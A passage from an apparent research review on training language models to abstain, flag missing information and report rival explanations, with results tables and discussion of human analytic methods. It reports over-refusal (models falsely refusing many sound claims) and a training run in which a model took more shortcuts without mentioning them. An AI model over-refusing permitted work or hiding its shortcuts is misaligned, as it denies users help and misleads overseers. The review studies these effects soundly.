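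|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Starting model, five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 50.4% | 23.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Full training, no reward for the gap | 64.5% | 50.2% | 55.9% | 17.2% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for false abstention | 82.4% | 63.8% | 46.1% | 36.2% |
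| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.5% |

Abstain-R1 identified what information was missing more often than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that did so 46.5% of the time. But rewarding this behavior added only about five points. Much of the ability came from the supervised fine-tuning that preceded reinforcement learning. Without that fine-tuning, reinforcement learning reached 8.5%.

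The last two rows show that abstention training can make a model worse on answerable questions. Abstain-R1 wrongly abstained on a fifth of them, compared with one in 200 for the version trained without unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on them was about ten percentage points lower. Removing the penalty for false abstention improved results on unanswerable questions but nearly doubled false abstentions, so a developer who looked only at the unanswerable questions would have chosen that version.

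A model that names the missing information comes closer to reporting rivals than one that only refuses to answer, because the missing information shows how the remaining answers differ. If a model replies to the fruit puzzle that the number of pieces is missing, the reader knows what to ask the shopper. "I don't know" would fit any open question, so a grader can't tell whether the model understood this one. But naming the missing information doesn't list the rivals, and some rivals don't differ by a single missing fact. The judge also has only one reference answer for each question, so it may reject a valid answer that names different missing information.

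*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores five kinds of reply to a problem with a missing premise. Asking for the premise scores 1, giving an answer in terms of the unknown (a conditional answer) scores 0.6, and abstaining scores 0.3. A definite answer based on a stated assumption scores −0.3, and a silent guess scores −1. The conditional answer comes closest to listing rival explanations, since a formula containing the unknown covers every possible answer.

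On 274 held-out problems, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 57.2, compared with 49.4 for one rewarded for plain refusal and 5.3 for one trained only on answerable problems. The test used the same ranking of replies as the training reward, which favours the method. Abstention appeared quickly during training, while questions and conditional answers became common more slowly.

Applying the penalty for stated assumptions to reports on rival explanations would be a mistake. In the treatment lottery, the answer "0.30, if the treatment helps all three groups equally" would probably lose points because it is definite but rests on an assumption. But it names the assumption that would settle the question, which is one of the four parts of a good report.

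### Refusing to act on an unsupported claim

Maths problems with a missing number can be clearly labelled unanswerable. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, studied the less formal judgment of whether evidence supports a causal claim. The flawed claims had defects such as confounding, a low survey response rate, or data only on survivors.

The main prompt gave the model a flawed analysis and told the model to act on it, without asking it to evaluate the claim. This resembles ordinary use, since people who ask for a marketing plan seldom ask whether their sales figures support their conclusions. A reply was correct only if it treated the claim as unsupported, and a plan followed by a disclaimer did not count.

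Yin compared four groups:

- The baseline was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.
- The reasoning group was R1-Distill-14B, a model trained for general reasoning.
- The trained group was the baseline after supervised fine-tuning on 1,063 examples, followed by GRPO with a model judge supplying the reward.
- The scrambled group had the same training, except that the fine-tuning examples paired claims with answers written for other claims.

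| Group | Correct refusal when told to act | Correct refusal when asked to evaluate | False refusal of sound claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25% | 75–85% | 8.9% |
| Reasoning | 10% | 60–75% | 28.5% |
| Trained | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Scrambled | 5% | 7.5% | 91.1% |

The trained group's refusals named the particular defect in each claim. The group wrongly refused only 3 of 281 sound claims, so it had not learned to refuse everything. In the scrambled group, training on the same claims and answers, but mismatched, produced a useless model, so the match between claims and answers mattered.

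The study is small. Each figure in the first column comes from 40 rated replies, but those replies are repeated attempts at only eight task templates. Yin's 95% interval for the trained group has a lower limit of 91%, calculated as if the 40 replies were independent tasks. With eight successes in eight tasks, the same formula gives a lower limit of 68%. The training examples came from the same task families as the test items, and Yin doesn't rule out overlap between the two sets. Only five of the 281 sound claims were explicitly held out. The experiments covered just one model family, although the gain appeared at three model sizes.

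The ratings are another weakness. Yin used two language-model sessions to rate the replies, without revealing which group had written each one, and did not record which models they were. The two sessions gave matching ratings for all 160 replies to the prompts that urged action, but this doesn't show that human experts would rate them the same way.

The false refusal figures came from an automatic judge that had proved unreliable elsewhere. It marked 56.2% of the scrambled group's replies to flawed claims as correct, while the blind raters accepted 5.0%, so the 91.1% figure needs some caution. For the trained group, the raters rechecked 18 replies to sound claims, including the three that the judge had flagged. They found no false refusals in one session and one in the other.

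The study also can't show that reinforcement learning helped, because supervised fine-tuning alone already reached 100% and left no room for improvement. The scrambling affected only the fine-tuning, and 60 steps of GRPO with the ordinary reward did not repair the scrambled group. Both results suggest that the models learned the behavior mostly from the fine-tuning examples.

### Whether training changes judgment or only wording

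Yin's baseline model correctly rejected at least 75% of the flawed claims when asked to evaluate them, but only 25% when told to act. Much of the training's effect may therefore have been to make the model volunteer a judgment it could already make. That would help someone who doesn't know to ask, but it wouldn't mean the model had become better at weighing evidence.

The trained model almost never checked the numbers, for example by recalculating a rate or comparing two groups. It may have learned to recognise the kind of story that usually has a defect. A model that mentions non-response whenever it sees a survey would do well on flawed surveys, but it would also reject a survey that nearly everybody answered. On CausalDS, models similarly abstained on some settled questions after noticing a hidden cause.

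Other studies confirm that models can recognise a problem without reporting it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, searched models' written reasoning for signs that they had noticed missing information. After ordinary GRPO training, one 30-billion-parameter model noticed the gap in 77.8% of unanswerable questions but abstained on only 63.6%. When it noticed the gap but did not abstain, it typically invented the missing information. After Gu and colleagues trained models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, the models abstained in nearly all the cases where they noticed a gap.

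Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, examined the internal activity of 11 models as they processed impossible maths and coding questions, such as finding the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. A single direction in this activity distinguished impossible questions from answerable ones before the models wrote anything. Given one question of each kind, it identified the impossible one about 94% of the time. Yet the models often answered the impossible questions anyway. Shifting the activity along this direction changed how often some models pointed out the problem, so the information could affect behaviour. However, these questions break formal rules, and it may be much harder for a model to represent that evidence leaves two explanations open.

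Training can also make a model's reports inaccurate without removing the relevant information from the model. Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded a model for making an unproved claim in a logic task until it made that claim almost every time, even when the claim was false. A classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before this training could still separate the cases where the claim was true from those where it was false.

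Rewarding a model for its wording can make its reports less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts then fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

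A better test of judgment would use pairs of claims that differ in one decisive number. For example, two versions of a survey could both find that nearly all respondents are satisfied, but with 30% of customers replying in the first and 98% in the second. A model that has learned only the wording would give both the same verdict, while one that weighs the evidence would accept a conclusion about all customers only in the second case.

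## Getting rival explanations by prompting and procedure, without retraining

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can change its sampling settings, reword the prompt or make it follow a set procedure. Scientists and intelligence analysts have long followed similar procedures themselves, and researchers have tested some of these procedures in controlled experiments.

### Sampling more, or asking level by level

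The cheapest change is to make the output more random. A higher temperature makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often. *HypoSpace* tried three temperatures on its hard Boolean puzzles. In a separate test, it let models make three times as many proposals as there were rules to find. The table gives coverage:

| Model | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 | Three times as many proposals |
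|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23% | 17% | 25% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 14% | 11% | 13% |

Neither change reliably raised coverage. Noise could be hiding small effects, since Claude Opus 4 did worse at the middle temperature than at either extreme. Gemini's drop to 37% must reflect some other difference between the runs, because an extra proposal can't remove a rule the model has already found.

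*HypoSpace* also tried asking for hypotheses one level of complexity at a time: rules with no logical operators, then rules with exactly one, and so on. The published percentages match whole numbers out of 78 rules, 29 of which have four or five operators, so they convert into counts:

| Model | Rules found with the usual prompt | Rules found level by level | Of these, rules with four or five operators |
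|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 | 24 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 22 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 26 | 29 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Four models found more rules this way and three found fewer. Models also found a few of the rules with four or five operators, which every model had missed with the usual prompt. The method may work best as a supplement to the usual prompt. Grok 4's two lists together contain at least 31 rules, more than any single list, though they took twice as many proposals.

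*HypoSpace* helped the models by dividing the proposals among the levels in proportion to the number of valid rules at each. It took those numbers from the complete list, which a real user wouldn't have. A user could instead keep asking at each level until the model produced only repeats and mistakes, but *HypoSpace* did not test that.

### Looking for the opposite

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. The rule was any three increasing numbers, and people could propose other triples to learn whether each one fitted. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might try 8-10-12, which fits, and become more confident. Trying 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the real rule but not the suspected one. The six people whose first announced answer was right had run 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess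 for every test that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

One remedy is to "consider the opposite", which means imagining how you would respond if the evidence had pointed the other way. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) cites a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which people who did this became less inclined to dismiss conflicting evidence.

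Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tried two such remedies on language models playing Wason's game. Each of the 80 games began with a triple that fitted at least four plausible rules, and the model had up to 45 turns. One prompt, Think-in-Opposites, told it to pick a property of its last triple and test a triple with the opposite property. The other, Dual-Goal, asked it to work out two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. These are the average shares of games in which a model guessed the rule:

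| | Usual prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with built-in reasoning on | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, matches only the results for models with reasoning on. Without reasoning, Dual-Goal cut Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 10%, perhaps because the model couldn't keep track of two rules.

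The prompts improved the choice of experiments, but the study didn't test whether models could report which rules were still possible. A game counted as a success if any guess was right, even if the model later abandoned it. The hidden rules were also generally broad, which favours this advice. When the true rule is narrower than the guess, testing an example that fits the guess can expose the error.

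### Keeping a register of hypotheses

The American geologist T. C. Chamberlin argued in 1890 that researchers grow attached to an explanation when it is the only one they have. His remedy, "multiple working hypotheses", was to develop several explanations at once. In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt added a routine called "strong inference", in which researchers list the alternatives, run an experiment that would exclude at least one, and repeat with the survivors. Platt credited this routine with the rapid progress of molecular biology. Both men argued from experience and examples, not from controlled comparisons.

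*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, software that an AI agent uses to follow a similar routine. The agent enters each hypothesis in a register with a probability and an observation that would test it. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence that it certifies as sound. It can mark a hypothesis "supported" at 0.8 or above and "refuted" at 0.2 or below. If it can't test a hypothesis further, it marks it "dormant" and gives a reason. The software keeps every entry, so a reader can see, for example, that one hypothesis started at 0.35 and ended as refuted at 0.16.

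Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours and why. They ran one question three times with each of three base models:

| Base model | Hypotheses per run | Most rounds of refining or merging (average) | Hypotheses left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.7 | 4.7 | None |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7 | 1.7 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 0.7 | None in two runs, all three in the other |

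In its failed run, GPT-4.1 did calculations but never linked the results to a hypothesis. The protocol evidently requires a model capable of following it.

They also compared GPT-5.5 using the register with GPT-5.5 using an ordinary planning procedure. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating a stated belief, partly because only the agent with the register had a tool for recording beliefs. The measured benefit of the register is a record that people can check. The study didn't compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions or count how many valid explanations each one missed.

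The record can also make weak reasoning look rigorous, because the agent sets the probabilities and judges its own evidence. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have judged these hypotheses well or may have tested them too leniently. The published rules also let the probabilities of incompatible hypotheses add up to more than 1, so an agent could mark two of them as supported.

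Dormant entries may be the most useful ones for a report on rival explanations, since some of them are still possible. But an unresolved hypothesis also becomes dormant when the agent merges it into another, so the reader has to check why each entry is dormant.

### Trying to break a claim first

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose that agents analysing scientific data should search first for ways a claim could fail. An agent analysing a fixed dataset can try one statistical method after another until a result looks publishable, without the check that a software agent gets from running its program. Fa and Culjak want every claim from such an analysis to come with the best attempt to refute it, including alternative explanations and checks that should refute the claim if it is false. They argue that researchers no longer have much excuse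 for skipping this step, because analysis takes much less effort with agents.

The paper relies almost entirely on argument. Its one experiment shows that instructions can steer what agents report, but it does not show that the proposed standard works. Two agents analysed the same US health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, the other was told to find no association, and each reported what it was told to find.

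The two results conflict less than they seem to. On a 27-point depression scale, the first agent found that symptoms were 0.045 points lower for each extra 10 units of vitamin D. The second agent reported its result per unit, which converts to an increase of 0.005 points per 10 units, with a 95% interval from −0.050 to +0.060. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule it out.

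Some evidence supports a related method, POPPER, which Fa and Culjak cite. This 2025 system by Kexin Huang and colleagues designs a series of tests to try to refute a hypothesis, and limits the rate of false positives. It performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time. But POPPER only reanalyses existing data, so it can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same observations in that kind of data.

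### Trials with intelligence analysts

The human procedure with the most relevant trials is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA developed. An analyst draws a table with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. The analyst removes evidence that doesn't help separate the hypotheses and adds up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. Finally, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items and lists future observations that could change it. Heuer calls the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process" in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*.

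The scoring rule discards useful information. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives the example of a hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. This hypothesis loses to one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, although four of the five pieces of evidence fit the first hypothesis very well.

To test ACH, the researchers randomly assigned 50 UK intelligence analysts either to learn and use it or to work without a set method. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, treating the characteristics as independent, the man had a 46% chance of being a Conda and a 31% chance of being a Dengo. Dhami and colleagues reported what the analysts did:

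| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Considered all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each piece separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH made the analysts more thorough but not noticeably more accurate. One reason may be that it gives no guidance on prior probabilities, which mattered a great deal here. Without the population shares, the most likely tribe would have been the Acanda, who make up only 5% of the population. Another may be that only five of the 25 analysts followed its rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, so the trial tested ACH as analysts actually use it.

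The same analysts gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without. Mandel and colleagues found that the average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Rescaling each analyst's numbers to add up to 100% and then averaging them across all 50 analysts cut the error by 61%. A program could rescale the probabilities in a model's list the same way, after setting aside some probability for unlisted explanations.

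*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports a larger trial with more realistic evidence, such as informants who may be unreliable. The 227 participants, all university graduates, judged whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist. The ACH group's probabilities were no more consistent than those of the group given no method.

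Language models can now fill in tables like these. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool that finds evidence and records how each piece bears on two opposing judgments. In one example about dependence on China for magnets, most of the evidence described problems that both judgments took for granted, so it didn't help choose between them. The answer depended on whether the dependent country and its allies could expand their own production fast enough. This is close to a good report, but it is one worked example without a comparison group. Zhong and colleagues gave several models structured analytic techniques in HypoArena and found that the effects varied by model.

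### What the 1.5% figure means

One finding seems to count against all these procedures. Ríos-García and colleagues statistically modeled what predicts success in their study of more than 25,000 runs by science agents. The base model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, while the scaffold, the software that prompts the model and runs its tools, accounted for 1.5%.

But they compared only two general-purpose scaffolds, one in which the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text and one in which it makes the calls through a structured interface. Neither makes a model list rivals, keep a register or look for counterexamples, so the figure is weak evidence about procedures that do. A share of variance also depends on how much the options differ, and these two scaffolds were much more alike than the three base models. Finally, a scaffold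 that accounts for 1.5% of the variance could still change the success rate by more than 1.5 percentage points.

In another, more discouraging experiment, they started agents partway through an investigation by replaying steps from an earlier successful run. In tasks that required testing hypotheses, one or two good opening steps didn't help, and agents improved only when they received all but the last step or two. However, the experiment didn't test the effect of giving agents instructions to follow throughout.

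Wason's game gives a more direct comparison. Switching to the Dual-Goal procedure, with no other change, raised Qwen3-14B's success from 34% to 58% with reasoning on. With the usual prompt, success ranged from 6% for the weakest model to 73% for the strongest, so the choice of model mattered more than the procedure. Anyone adopting a procedure should test it on the model they plan to use, since asking level by level helped some models and hurt others.
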